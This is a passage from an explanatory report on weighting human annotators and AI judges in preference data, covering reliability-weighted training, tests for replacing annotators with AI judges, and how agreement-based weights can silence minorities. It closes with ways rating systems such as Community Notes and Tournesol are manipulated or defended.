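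Huang and colleagues added RGPO to direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, so an answer's lead depends on how much training has raised its probability compared with the other answer's. For comparison, they also trained with labels from an equal vote. They tested all three methods on two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and two datasets, for a total of twelve comparisons.

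On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate in all twelve comparisons. The typical gain was about 2.4 percentage points, and eight of the gains were statistically significant. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, RGPO helped in ten of twelve comparisons. The largest gains came where ordinary training had sharply lowered scores. On one dataset, SimPO cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO the score was 26.1%, still lower than with no preference training.

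The researchers also ran DPO with each half of the method removed. They used Llama and MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators judged 10,461 pairs.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with equal-vote labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the least confident items | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO's loss weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO's labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
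| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the benefit came from RGPO's labels. The loss weights did almost nothing alone, but added about one point when combined with the better labels. Favoring skilled annotators may not be why the labels helped, because RGPO also removed many more doubtful pairs. It classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. Dropping pairs on which annotators reported low confidence did nearly as well as RGPO's labels on Arena-Hard, though not on AlpacaEval 2. A fairer test would use equal voting to drop as many pairs as RGPO did.

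The very low reliability scores also call for caution, because many of the annotators who received them had labeled only a few items and their estimates needed shrinkage. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each verdict's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. They found consistent differences between positions, but the gains on that dataset are weak evidence for weighting individuals by skill.

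### The share of comparisons as a voting weight

An annotator who labels more comparisons has more influence, as the prolific workers in Anthropic's early project did. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly how much in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed set of features, such as length or politeness, and that the model receives the same mix of prompts in use as in training.

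Under these assumptions, pooled training has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that, for each prompt, picks an annotator at random and follows her choice. Her chance of being picked equals her share of the training comparisons on that prompt. An annotator who supplied 4% of a prompt's comparisons therefore gets 4% of the weight on that prompt, whether or not the developer intended that.

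Loss weights multiply these shares. Doubling an annotator's loss weight has the same effect on the best fit as counting each of her labels twice. An expert with a loss weight of 5 who labels 100 comparisons has less influence than a novice with a weight of 1 who labels 1,000, so a developer who weights by skill also has to consider how many labels each annotator provides. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that weights that vary by annotator and prompt can make pooled training produce any weighted average of the annotators' preferences, while equal weights on every prompt allow at most one result.

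In the same analysis, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that overstating one's preferences always helps in the standard Bradley-Terry setting, where the frequency of a choice reflects the strength of the preference, and that overstating them further always helps a little more. Suppose an annotator supplies 10% of the comparisons on some topic and mildly prefers short answers. If she answers as she feels each time, she picks the short answer in 70% of cases and contributes 7 percentage points to the overall support for short answers. If she always picks the short answer, she contributes 10.

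The gain disappears if every annotator picks the output she prefers, however slight her preference. Her labels then show which output she prefers but not how strongly, and reversing any of them could hurt her but never help her. This guarantee holds when the developer fixes the shares in advance, but it doesn't cover competence weights estimated from the same labels, because annotators could then change their weights by changing their answers.

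### AI judges and people in the same dataset

The log-odds formula applies to people and AI judges alike. It weights each by their competence on the kind of item in question, so there is no need for a fixed ratio between human and AI weights. If an AI judge is right 90% of the time on questions about drug doses and a layperson 65%, the ideal weights are 2.20 and 0.62. If the AI judge is right 60% of the time about whether local patients will understand a leaflet and the layperson 80%, the ideal weights are 0.41 and 1.39.

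Evidence on real tasks is similarly mixed. Liu and colleagues cite results in which training on AI feedback worked as well as training on human feedback for summaries and dialogue, and cost much less. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests AI systems on decisions that European executives face, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess such open-ended work, but it tried only one AI judge.

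Copies of one AI judge can outvote people, just as they outvoted a better AI judge in the earlier example. Suppose a developer runs an AI judge with 80% accuracy five times, and all five runs choose A, while two specialists with 90% accuracy choose B. If she counts the runs as five independent judges, the odds are 4⁵ to 9², or about 13 to 1, in favor of A. But if the model nearly always repeats itself, the five runs are one piece of evidence, and the odds are 81 to 4, or about 20 to 1, in favor of B.

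In training, the imbalance can be much larger because AI labels are cheap. If a dataset has 10,000 comparisons from people and 990,000 from one AI judge, spread over the same prompts, people have 1% of the vote by the reasoning of Wojtowicz and colleagues. To give people half the vote, each human comparison would need 99 times the loss weight of an AI comparison, and the reward model would then depend heavily on the noise in 10,000 labels.

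It often makes more sense to send each item to whichever judge is better at it. The developer can route drug doses to the AI judge and readability to patients, so neither has to outvote the other. Some methods that Liu and colleagues describe choose both the comparison and the judge, to learn as much as possible from each label. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one verdict gives about the lead is slope² × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that this judge prefers A. On a close call, a judge with a slope of 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with a slope of 0.5, so close calls should go to the judges with the highest slopes. When one output leads by 4 points, the judge with a slope of 0.5 provides about 20 times as much information, because the other judge almost always picks the winner, which reveals little about the size of the lead.

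Some developers send items to people when the AI judge's confidence is low. This can bias a comparison between two AI systems if the judge's confidence is low more often for one system's answers, because people then grade more of that system's work. Having people also grade a random sample of the high-confidence items helps measure the judge's errors on them.

### Tests for replacing an annotator

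Before giving an AI judge the same weight as a person, a developer can test whether it judges about as well as one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the AI judge with each annotator in turn, measuring how well each matches the remaining annotators. The AI judge gets a small allowance because it is cheaper, and it passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

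That test works only if the same people label every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the AI judge's label. It measures agreement, corrected for chance, before and after the swap. The AI judge passes if the data show that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if human agreement is 0.60, agreement after the swap must be reliably above 0.56.

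Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is poor evidence about another. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it where human agreement is below 0.2, because people then share too little opinion for an AI judge to match.

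Passing the test supports giving the AI judge one ordinary vote on that task. It doesn't justify replacing all three annotators with the same model, because the test replaces only one of the three human labels on each item. The test also can't detect a mistake that the AI judge and the annotators share, because a shared mistake raises agreement.

### How many human labels an AI judge can save

Developers could also use AI judges to get more out of a small number of expert labels. Suppose an AI judge marks 82% of a new model's answers as correct. Experts also check 500 of the model's answers and mark 90% correct, while the AI judge marks 82% of the same 500 correct. The developer adds the 8-point difference to the AI judge's overall figure and gets 90%. This correction removes the AI judge's bias on average, but the developer still needs enough expert labels to measure that bias accurately.

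*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that when an AI judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited AI verdicts.

The number of expert labels saved depends on ρ, the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and the experts'. Using the AI judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), and Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half under the condition above. In the example, suppose the AI judge is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers. It flags 9% of all answers rightly and another 9% wrongly, so half of its flags are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.39 and the multiplier is at most 1.64, so 610 expert labels with the AI judge are equivalent to at most 1,000 without it.

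High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a judge saves any expert labels. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that ignores the answers and marks a random 95% of them correct will agree with the experts 90.5% of the time. It will also get the model's average score exactly right, but it will save no expert labels.

In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the best possible multiplier was usually below two, and often well below. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Those models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models developers use. Letting the AI judge report probabilities raised the multiplier somewhat, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was the stronger one.

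The limit applies only to measuring a model's score without bias, not to training, where developers may accept some bias in exchange for many more labels. It is also looser when judging is easier than answering. If the AI judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum multiplier rises from two to four. The same limit applies to crowdworkers whose majority is less accurate than the model they evaluate.

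Within these bounds, the corrections are still useful. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested two of them on four datasets and found that, on average, they gave better results than a small number of expert labels alone. The method that did better overall was less consistent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the AI judge's rates of false alarms and correct detections in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output, which helps when the judge is good at some kinds and poor at others.

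### Why agreement can't show that a judge is better than people

A weak judge can rank strong models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Two models get all of those right, plus some that the judge gets wrong, so their accuracies are 85% and 95%. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, a model is marked wrong wherever it is right and the judge is not, so the less accurate model scores 95% and the more accurate one scores 85%.

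Measuring an AI judge by its agreement with human labels underrates a judge that is better than the people who wrote them. If the labels are right 90% of the time on two-answer questions, a perfect AI judge agrees with them 90% of the time, while a judge that repeats every human label, including the mistakes, agrees 100% of the time. A developer who set weights by agreement would give more weight to the less accurate judge.

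Agreement can support the weaker claim that an AI judge predicts the group's opinion better than a typical member does. Omar and colleagues found that in many of the cases where an AI judge passed their test, adding it raised agreement. That is a good reason to give it more weight if the aim is to learn what the group thinks, but not necessarily if the aim is to find the truth, because the AI judge might have picked up the group's errors more thoroughly than any one person.

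To find out whether an AI judge is more accurate than people, the developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the same people, which she can get by, for example, running the code, finding the original source or waiting for the outcome. She needs it only where the two disagree. Suppose an AI judge and the human labels differ on 100 of 1,000 two-answer questions, and specialists who don't know which answer came from which source find the AI judge right on 70 of them and the human labels right on 30. On the other 900, both are right or both are wrong, so the AI judge is four percentage points more accurate on this set, even though the developer doesn't know the overall accuracy of either. The method fails if the specialists share the mistakes of one side, and it doesn't apply to questions of taste, where the developer wants to know the people's preferences themselves.

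## Check whether weighting silences a minority

Scoring annotators by how often they agree with one another measures competence only if most disagreements come from mistakes. When people disagree because their values or experiences differ, the score measures conformity, and weighting by it gives the minority less influence.

### Eight annotators against two

Suppose ten annotators decide whether comments are offensive. Eight hold one view of what counts as offensive and two hold another. The two views lead to the same answer on 70% of the comments and opposite answers on the other 30%. Each annotator answers according to their own view 95% of the time and gives the other answer by mistake 5% of the time. The developer treats the majority's answer as correct.

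1. Each of the eight matches that answer 95% of the time.
2. Each of the two matches it 95% of the time on uncontested comments but only 5% of the time on contested ones. Their overall score is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 68%.
3. The log-odds weights are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for each of the eight and log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75 for each of the two.
4. The two together have 1.51 of a total weight of 25.06. Their share of the influence falls from 20% to about 6%.

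The two annotators are exactly as careful as the eight, but their lower weight also applies to uncontested comments. If such a comment goes to both of them and one of the eight, the third annotator's weight of 2.94 exceeds their combined 1.51, so the third annotator decides the label alone. The label is then wrong 5% of the time, compared with 0.7% under an equal vote.

On contested comments, the harm from weighting depends on what the developer records. If all ten people label every comment and she keeps only the winning answer, weighting changes little, because the majority of eight nearly always wins anyway. If she records the share of support for each answer, weighting lowers the minority's average share from 23% to 10%.

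### How the weights can reinforce themselves

Most projects can't afford ten labels per item. Suppose three randomly chosen annotators label each comment. The developer scores each annotator by how well they agree with the combined labels, uses those scores as weights to combine the labels again, and repeats.

| Weights in use | Minority's score | Majority's score | Minority's share of weight | Contested comments labeled the minority's way |
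|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | – | 20% | 11% |
| First estimate | 76% | 95% | 9% | 5% |
| Second estimate | 70% | 95% | 6.5% | 5% |

With equal votes, both minority annotators sometimes get the same comment and outvote the third person. The first weights prevent this. The new labels contain fewer of the minority's answers, so the minority annotators match the labels less often and lose more weight. After the second estimate, the labels stop changing and the share stays at 6.5%. The minority's answer still appears on 5% of contested comments, but nearly always because someone from the majority made a mistake.

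In this example, the weights entrench the majority without removing the minority, but ordinary quality control could remove it. A developer who drops anyone scoring below 75% would keep the two annotators after the first estimate and drop them after the second, although their judgments had not changed.

Training an AI judge on these labels can strengthen the effect, because the judge learns the majority's view. If the developer adds ten such judges to the original panel of ten people, each with the same weight as a majority annotator, the minority's share falls below 3%. If the developer later uses one of those judges to write the gold answers, a new annotator who shares the minority's view will start with a low score.

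### Evidence for each step

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement-based scores find careless annotators or dissenters. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified "spammers" with the help of other evidence, such as attention checks. The spammers were 19 of the 123 people who rated the safety of chatbot conversations in one dataset, and 40 of the 207 crowdworkers who answered a survey about their work in the other. The researchers then removed the lowest-scoring annotators according to MACE, CrowdTruth and average agreement with others.

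On the survey, no method distinguished spammers from genuine annotators more accurately than removing nobody. On the safety ratings, MACE and average agreement improved accuracy slightly at first, but accuracy declined once they had removed more than 2–4% of annotators. After about 5% had been removed, every method moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. Most spammers were hard to distinguish from other annotators, and the recognizable ones gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people more often than a thoughtful dissenter does. This evidence comes from only two datasets, but few researchers keep the data they discard.

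Tests for AI judges can favor the majority in the same way. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of annotators who gave different answers. An AI judge that followed the larger group usually passed their test for replacing an annotator, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They recommend variants of the test for developers who want to represent each perspective. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that real AI judges with no demographic profile in their instructions tended to align with White, college-educated annotators. Adding a profile had little effect on average, so developers can't assume that telling an AI judge to answer as a member of a missing group will supply that group's view.

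The closest real case of the whole loop involves Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google that closes at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied it. Developers used its scores to label datasets, filter training text for language models, and grade the resulting models. The classifier wrongly flagged African American English and LGBTQ content more often than other text, so filtering removed more of that content, and grading the models with the same classifier could not reveal the loss.

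Hartmann and colleagues describe their evidence for this loop as qualitative, and it concerns one classifier, not weights on many judges. Nobody seems to have tracked a minority's weight through several rounds of real labeling and training. The first step, in which agreement scores penalize dissenters, is well supported. The full loop is inferred from the arithmetic and from cases like this one, and we don't know how large its effect usually is.

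### Estimating competence within groups

One way to avoid the first step is to compare annotators only with people who share their background. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts MACE so that each item has a separate correct answer for each group. An annotator's competence is the probability that she reports her group's answer instead of answering carelessly. The model needs each annotator's group label as well as the verdicts. In the eight-and-two example, accurate estimates would give everyone a competence of 95% and restore the minority's 20% share.

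Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, split 80–20 between two groups, and 500 yes-or-no items with five verdicts each. They varied how often the groups disagreed, from never to always, and how often people answered carelessly, from 0 to 25%. Dawid-Skene, MACE, majority voting and two other methods recovered the majority's answers well, but got more of the minority's answers wrong as disagreement rose. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the simulated annotators behaved much as NUTMEG assumes, with each group sharing one answer per item and making random errors, so these results show how well it works when its assumptions hold.

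Small groups need much more data. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five verdicts per item were enough to recover its answers with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 were not enough. With five verdicts per item, almost 60% of the items get no verdict from a group that small. NUTMEG also infers each group's answers from that group's verdicts alone, so if a group has only two members, there is no way to tell from their disagreements which one made a mistake.

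The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used NUTMEG to process ratings of politeness and offensiveness, trained classifiers on the resulting labels, and checked how closely the predictions matched the split of opinion in each demographic group. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than those trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another, and they suggest that opinions in this dataset did not divide by demographic group.

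The method's main requirement is therefore group labels that match the disagreement. If the two dissenters in the example are a man and a woman, dividing the annotators by gender leaves each outnumbered within their own group. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that group identity does not uniformly predict what individuals think. Collecting data on group identity also means storing personal data. A developer could instead group people by how they label, but Ivey and colleagues did not test this.

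### Models that keep each annotator's view

Another approach is to combine the verdicts only after training. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained one network with a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share most of the network, so each is trained partly on everyone's labels. On 27,665 social media posts labeled for hate speech by 18 people, the majority vote of the predicted verdicts matched the real majority better than a model trained directly on majority labels did. The F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one figure out of 100, were 59.5 for the majority vote and 57.3 for the majority-label model. Training took about 22 minutes, compared with 21 for the majority-label model.

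On a dataset about emotions, the separate outputs did worse on four of six emotions, probably because some annotators had labeled too few items. When only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels each were included, the separate outputs did better on four of six, though most differences were small. In both datasets, disagreement among the predicted verdicts generally tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's confidence did. A developer can use this predicted disagreement to identify divisive items and send them to people, and can change the annotators' weights later without retraining.

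A majority vote of predicted verdicts can still outvote a minority, though. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) built a system that predicts which group a comment targets and then how members of that group would rate it. They argue that group members have the most relevant experience and the most at stake. Using information about the annotators cut the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 on a five-point scale. When the researchers used only one kind of question, questions about people's experiences online were as useful as demographic ones, so a developer may be able to collect less sensitive data.

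Even models designed to preserve disagreement predict dissenters' ratings less accurately. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*. When an annotator's disagreement with others was one standard deviation higher, the squared prediction error was higher by about 2.5% of its maximum. The number of ratings an annotator had supplied made no significant difference, so collecting more from each dissenter may not close the gap. The study is correlational, and some frequent dissenters are careless annotators whose ratings no model could predict.

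### When dissent really is a mistake

Defenders of agreement-based weights can fairly reply that much dissent is carelessness or error, and that protecting all of it would protect bad work. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured how much dissent is error. For 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, the test that Kohli gave to AI judges, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names, and said whether each reason made sense.

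In one pair, the first sentence was that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator said that the second follows from the first and gave the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but later rejected that reason, as did the other three annotators. Overall, the annotators rejected 11% of their own reasons, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels lost the support of everyone who had given them. An average of 1.5 labels per item survived, so much of the disagreement was not due to mistakes. If the other three annotators had decided which reasons were valid, only 1.28 would have survived, so letting peers judge the reasons brings back some of the pressure to conform. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these items, so the figures don't describe ordinary data.

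Written reasons take time, so a developer can first try three quicker tests. The developer can compare one of the two dissenters with a careless annotator who shares the majority's view but makes mistakes on a random 32% of all comments.

| Test | Dissenter | Careless annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority's view | 68% | 68% |
| Correct on gold items outside the dispute | 95% | 68% |
| Gives the same answer when asked again | 90% | 56% |
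| Agrees with a careful member of the same side | 90% | 66% |

The developer can't tell the two people apart by how often they agree with the majority, but can with any of the other tests. Fifty gold items would nearly always be enough. The developer has to choose items outside the dispute, such as ones with a checkable answer or ones that careful people on both sides answer the same way.

Repeated questions give a less clear result on real data. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers the same 200 questions twice, two weeks apart, choosing questions on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The crowdworkers repeated their answers only 74% of the time, and the most consistent person did so 81.5% of the time. A developer should therefore compare each annotator with others on the same items instead of expecting near-perfect consistency. Abercrombie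 and colleagues also proposed that stable disagreement indicates different perspectives, while unstable answers indicate ambiguity or poor work. Their small experiment did not confirm this, as experts' classifications of the items as subjective or ambiguous were not significantly related to the pattern of answers, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

Agreement among dissenters shows that their dissent is systematic, but they can still share a mistake, as the three annotators who picked Jacob Zuma did. If outside evidence shows that the minority is wrong on a question of fact, its members deserve less weight on that topic, but not on other topics.

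### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies have very different effects on the original panel of ten.

| How the developer sets weights | Minority's share, uncontested comments | Minority's share, contested comments |
|---|---|---|
| One weight each, from agreement | 6% | 6% |
| The same, with a floor at half the top weight | 11% | 11% |
| One weight per topic, from agreement | 20% | Votes reversed |
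| One weight each, from gold items outside the dispute | 20% | 20% |
| Weights estimated within groups | 20% | A separate answer for each group |

A floor on weights is simple and needs no group labels, but it protects careless annotators as much as dissenters. It also can't restore the full 20% unless the developer raises it to the highest weight, which gives everyone an equal vote.

A single overall weight can do worse than equal votes when annotators are specialists. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes the same problem for Dawid-Skene. Separate weights for each topic avoid this problem, but they can be the worst choice for a minority. If all the contested comments concern one topic, the two dissenters match the majority on 5% of them, and the formula gives each a weight of −2.94, so their votes count in favor of the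 view they reject. A developer who uses topic weights should set them from outside evidence and keep votes equal on topics where she has none.

With equal votes, the minority still loses eight to two. If its view should affect the result, the developer has to record the split, keep separate labels, or give the group more influence. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labeled safe. It proposes starting with a model of the majority's judgments and adding the rules that distinguish an underrepresented group, though this can only make the standard stricter. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* suggests giving minority or more sensitive annotators higher "quality" scores on subjective tasks. That may be a reasonable choice about whom to represent, but the word "quality"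 makes it hard to see that a choice was made.

Fairness to annotators is also different from fairness to the people the labels describe. *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2023) found that biased workers were common and could change the combined labels, and that the algorithms it tested were about equally unsatisfactory in accuracy and fairness. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) presents a way to adjust labels after majority voting, ideal weighting or Dawid-Skene, so that groups receive a given label at similar rates. This can limit the harm from a prejudiced majority, but it doesn't preserve what a minority of annotators thought.

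Whatever weights the developer chooses, she can publish unweighted results beside the weighted ones with almost no extra work. In the example, readers would see support for the minority's answer on contested comments drop from 23% to 10%, and could ask why. She should also break down the trained model's performance by annotator. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) scores a model against each annotator separately and averages the scores, so that people who labeled little count as much as those who labeled a lot. This average can still hide poor performance on the minority. A model that always gave the majority's answer would match the eight 95% of the time and the two 68% of the time, for an average of almost 90%. The developer should therefore also report the lowest scores, and run the tests for carelessness on those annotators before reducing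 anyone's weight.

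## Guard the weights against manipulation

The methods so far assume that judges answer as well as they can and that nobody tampers with the tests. But some people will have reasons to cheat. A company might want a model to recommend its products, or a contractor might want to look more skilled than she is. An attacker can target the verdicts, the reputation that earns a judge weight, or the test answers that define competence.

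### Verdicts, reputations and test answers

In the earlier panel, one expert is right 90% of the time and four other judges are each right 60% of the time. Suppose an attacker bribes one of the five to choose the wrong answer every time, and the developer doesn't notice and keeps the old weights.

| Corrupted judge | Panel accuracy, equal votes | Panel accuracy, ideal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 90.0% |
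| One of the 60% judges | 60.5% | 90.0% |
| The expert | 47.5% | 0% |

Weighting makes the panel safer if the attacker can reach only a weak judge, because the expert outvotes that judge. But it makes the expert far more valuable to corrupt. To be sure of winning, an attacker must corrupt three of the five judges under equal votes, but only the expert under ideal weights.

A careful attacker would have the expert lie only on the items the attacker cares about. If she lies on 5% of all items, including 5% of the gold items, her measured accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%. Her weight falls to 1.77, still above the other four's combined weight of 1.62, so every lie succeeds. On a test of 50 gold items, she would make only about two more mistakes than usual, which could easily be chance.

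An attacker who can't corrupt an established judge can have a new one answer honestly until it has enough weight, then lie on a few important items. A good record is evidence of skill, but not of how a judge will behave when there is something to gain.

Someone who can change the gold answers can shift the weights without corrupting any judge. Suppose a test has 100 two-answer items, and an attacker reverses the gold answers to the 15 that concern one company's products. An honest judge who is right 90% of the time now scores 78%, and her weight drops from 2.20 to 1.27. Another judge is equally good on the other 85 items but favors the company, so he gives the false answer 90% of the time on the 15 reversed items. He still scores 90% and keeps the full weight.

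Separate weights for each topic make this worse. The honest judge agrees with only 10% of the false answers, so the formula reverses her votes on this topic, as it did with the two dissenters in the previous section.

### A filter that relied on consensus

If the accepted answers come from the judges' own consensus, attackers can change them just by voting. The best-studied example is Community Notes, where users of the social network X write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. *Contributor scores*, an older page of its documentation, explains that raters get more weight if they are good at identifying which notes people with different viewpoints will find helpful. One purpose is to make manipulation harder.

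The algorithm predicts each rating by adding four quantities: how favorable ratings are overall, how lenient the rater is, how helpful the note is, and the rater's bias multiplied by the note's bias. If only one political side likes a note, the bias term accounts for most of that support, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. Under the basic rule, a note appears publicly if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its bias is between −0.5 and 0.5. A filter then removes raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's outcomes.

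In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the open-source Community Notes algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. They knew which notes deserved to appear because they had created them. Some of the raters were "bad raters", who rated unhelpful notes honestly but rated helpful ones as unhelpful to suppress them.

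When less than about 10% of raters were bad, the filter either removed most of them or missed a few who did little damage. When bad raters reached about 12% and misbehaved consistently, the system showed only unhelpful notes, even though the bad raters had not coordinated with one another.

To see why the filter stopped working, suppose for simplicity that 40% of notes deserve to appear, honest raters always recognize them, and bad raters get exactly those notes wrong.

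1. If the bad raters are too few to change any outcome, they match 60% of outcomes. This is below two-thirds, so the filter removes them.
2. If they manage to suppress a quarter of the helpful notes, they match 70% of outcomes and pass the filter. Honest raters now match only 90%.
3. If they suppress all the helpful notes, they match every outcome, while honest raters match 60%. The filter would now remove the honest raters.

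A small minority of bad raters can start this process because a note needs a high score to appear, and pulling it below the cutoff takes fewer ratings than outvoting everyone else. A similar loop can entrench a majority without anyone intending it, but here a minority causes it on purpose.

Truong and colleagues also simulated coordinated raters who suppressed helpful notes from only one political side. Suppressing all of those notes took about 20% of raters and barely affected notes from the other side. When honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side, a coordinated group as small as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. An auditor could detect this kind of attack because the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%. But the auditor would have to know which side each note favors, and the algorithm's own estimates of bias can be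 inaccurate.

These percentages depend on how the simulated raters behaved. Truong and colleagues represented each rater's bias as a single number, chose the bad raters at random, and used the June 2025 version of the code. X has about 1.3 million raters, so an attacker would need more than 150,000 accounts to reach 12%, which seems like a lot to recruit.

But some raters contribute far more than others. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) reran the algorithm on real ratings up to December 2025 with some raters left out. About 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings, and whether a note appeared often depended on a few dozen very active users. These users were more politically polarized than the rest, which doesn't mean they were manipulating the system. Still, an attacker who recruited people like them would probably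 need far fewer than 12% of accounts.

People have tried to organize ratings on the real Community Notes system. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note about Jacqueline Kennedy that reached "helpful" status about three hours after someone proposed it. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but reporters found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other.

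X has changed the system since the simulation. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaming Consensus* that a small number of coordinated accounts could make some low-quality notes appear to have support from people with opposing views. Several of them work on Community Notes, and they report that X has deployed defenses against this. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate alike, and waits for more ratings before it confirms that a note is helpful. The researchers analyzed only the core algorithm, so their results don't show how well the defenses work.

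Eight AI bots now write half of the notes, according to Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Raters still have to agree before a note appears, but X now supplies many of the notes as well as the algorithm that scores them.

### Tournesol's limits on unverified accounts

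One person could open hundreds of accounts and outvote everyone else, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. To prevent this, a system can check that each account belongs to a different person and limit the influence of accounts it can't check, instead of judging raters by whether they match the consensus. Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which they would recommend more widely, uses such checks and limits.

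Tournesol calculates its scores with software called Solidago, which Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe in detail. It assigns voting rights in four steps:

1. Users who confirm an email address from a trusted domain, such as who.int, start with a trust of 1. Addresses from public services such as Proton Mail don't count, because one person can easily create many of them.
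2. Users can vouch for others. A fully trusted user who vouches for n people passes 0.8/(5 + n) of trust to each. That is 0.13 for one person and 0.08 each for five. However many people she vouches for, she directly passes on less than 0.8 in total.
3. Nobody's trust can exceed 1, however many people vouch for them.
4. On each video, users with little or no trust still get a small vote, but the total extra voting power they receive can't exceed 2 + 0.1 × the total trust of those who rated the video.

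Suppose 30 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video. The combined weight of accounts with no trust is then limited to 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 units. If 500 such accounts rate the video, each gets 0.01 of a vote, and together they have 5 of the 35 units, or 14%, compared with 94% if every account had one vote. Opening another 500 accounts would halve each account's vote and leave their total at 5 units. If only five unverified people rate the video, each gets a full vote, so genuine newcomers lose no weight when there are few of them.

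People who receive trust can vouch for others, so an attacker could try to build a long chain of fake accounts. Hoang and colleagues prove that the total trust that depends on one user's vouches, directly or through such chains, is at most four times the trust she would have without them. This limits the damage a corrupted user can do.

Videos that no trusted user has rated are the most vulnerable, because two fake accounts can cast all the votes on them. But a further rule lets each unit of voting power move a video's internal score by at most 0.1, so two units can raise the displayed score from 0 to at most about 20 out of 100.

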